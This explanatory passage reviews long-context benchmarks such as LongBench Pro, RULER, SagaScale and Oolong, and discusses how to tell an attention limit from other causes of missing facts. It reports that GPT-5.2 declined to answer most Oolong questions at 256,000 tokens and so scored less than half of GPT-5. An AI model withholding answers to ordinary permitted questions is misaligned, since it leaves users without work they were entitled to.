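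But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed almost unaffected by length, also left out far more of the expected facts on long lawsuits than on short ones. Length mattered more here because a question about a novel may depend on a few passages, while a summary of a lawsuit needs facts from many. *LongBench Pro* likewise concludes that the main difficulty is now relating distant parts of the text, rather than reading 256,000 tokens.

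These two readings are compatible. Training has largely solved retrieval for the best models. It is also improving their ability to combine facts, which matters more for summaries, but that ability started from a lower level and still declines as the input gets longer.

Several findings about 2024 models are therefore out of date. The effective lengths in RULER apply to the models of that time and reveal little about current ones. The strong position effect on simple questions has nearly disappeared in English. Whether retrieval works better than full context now depends on the material, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with full context on whole novels in *SagaScale* but worse on a large collection of mostly unrelated story chapters. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost coverage on longer inputs.

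### Telling a limit of the architecture from other causes

A summary can omit a fact because it had no room for it, because someone trimmed the document that contained it, or because the model chose a different fact, and none of these omissions is evidence about the model's attention.

Low scores on Oolong can be misleading because they partly reflect unanswered questions. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions about short texts and got 44.5% of those right, or 37% of the total. The newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or 17% of the total. Its total score was less than half of GPT-5's because it refused to answer most of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro returned no answer to 45% of the questions at that length because it used up its tokens while reasoning. At 512,000 tokens, this happened only 11.8% of the time, and its score rose slightly, which a fixed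 limit on attention would not produce.

Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the model and documents the same and changing one other thing, such as the space for reasoning. If the missing fact then appears, the architecture was able to supply it. For example, GPT-5.4 rose from 62% to 92% with a larger token allowance. To show a real limit of the architecture, researchers would have to train two models on the same data, one with ordinary attention and one with a design that doesn't dilute attention, and find that only the first loses coverage as documents are added.
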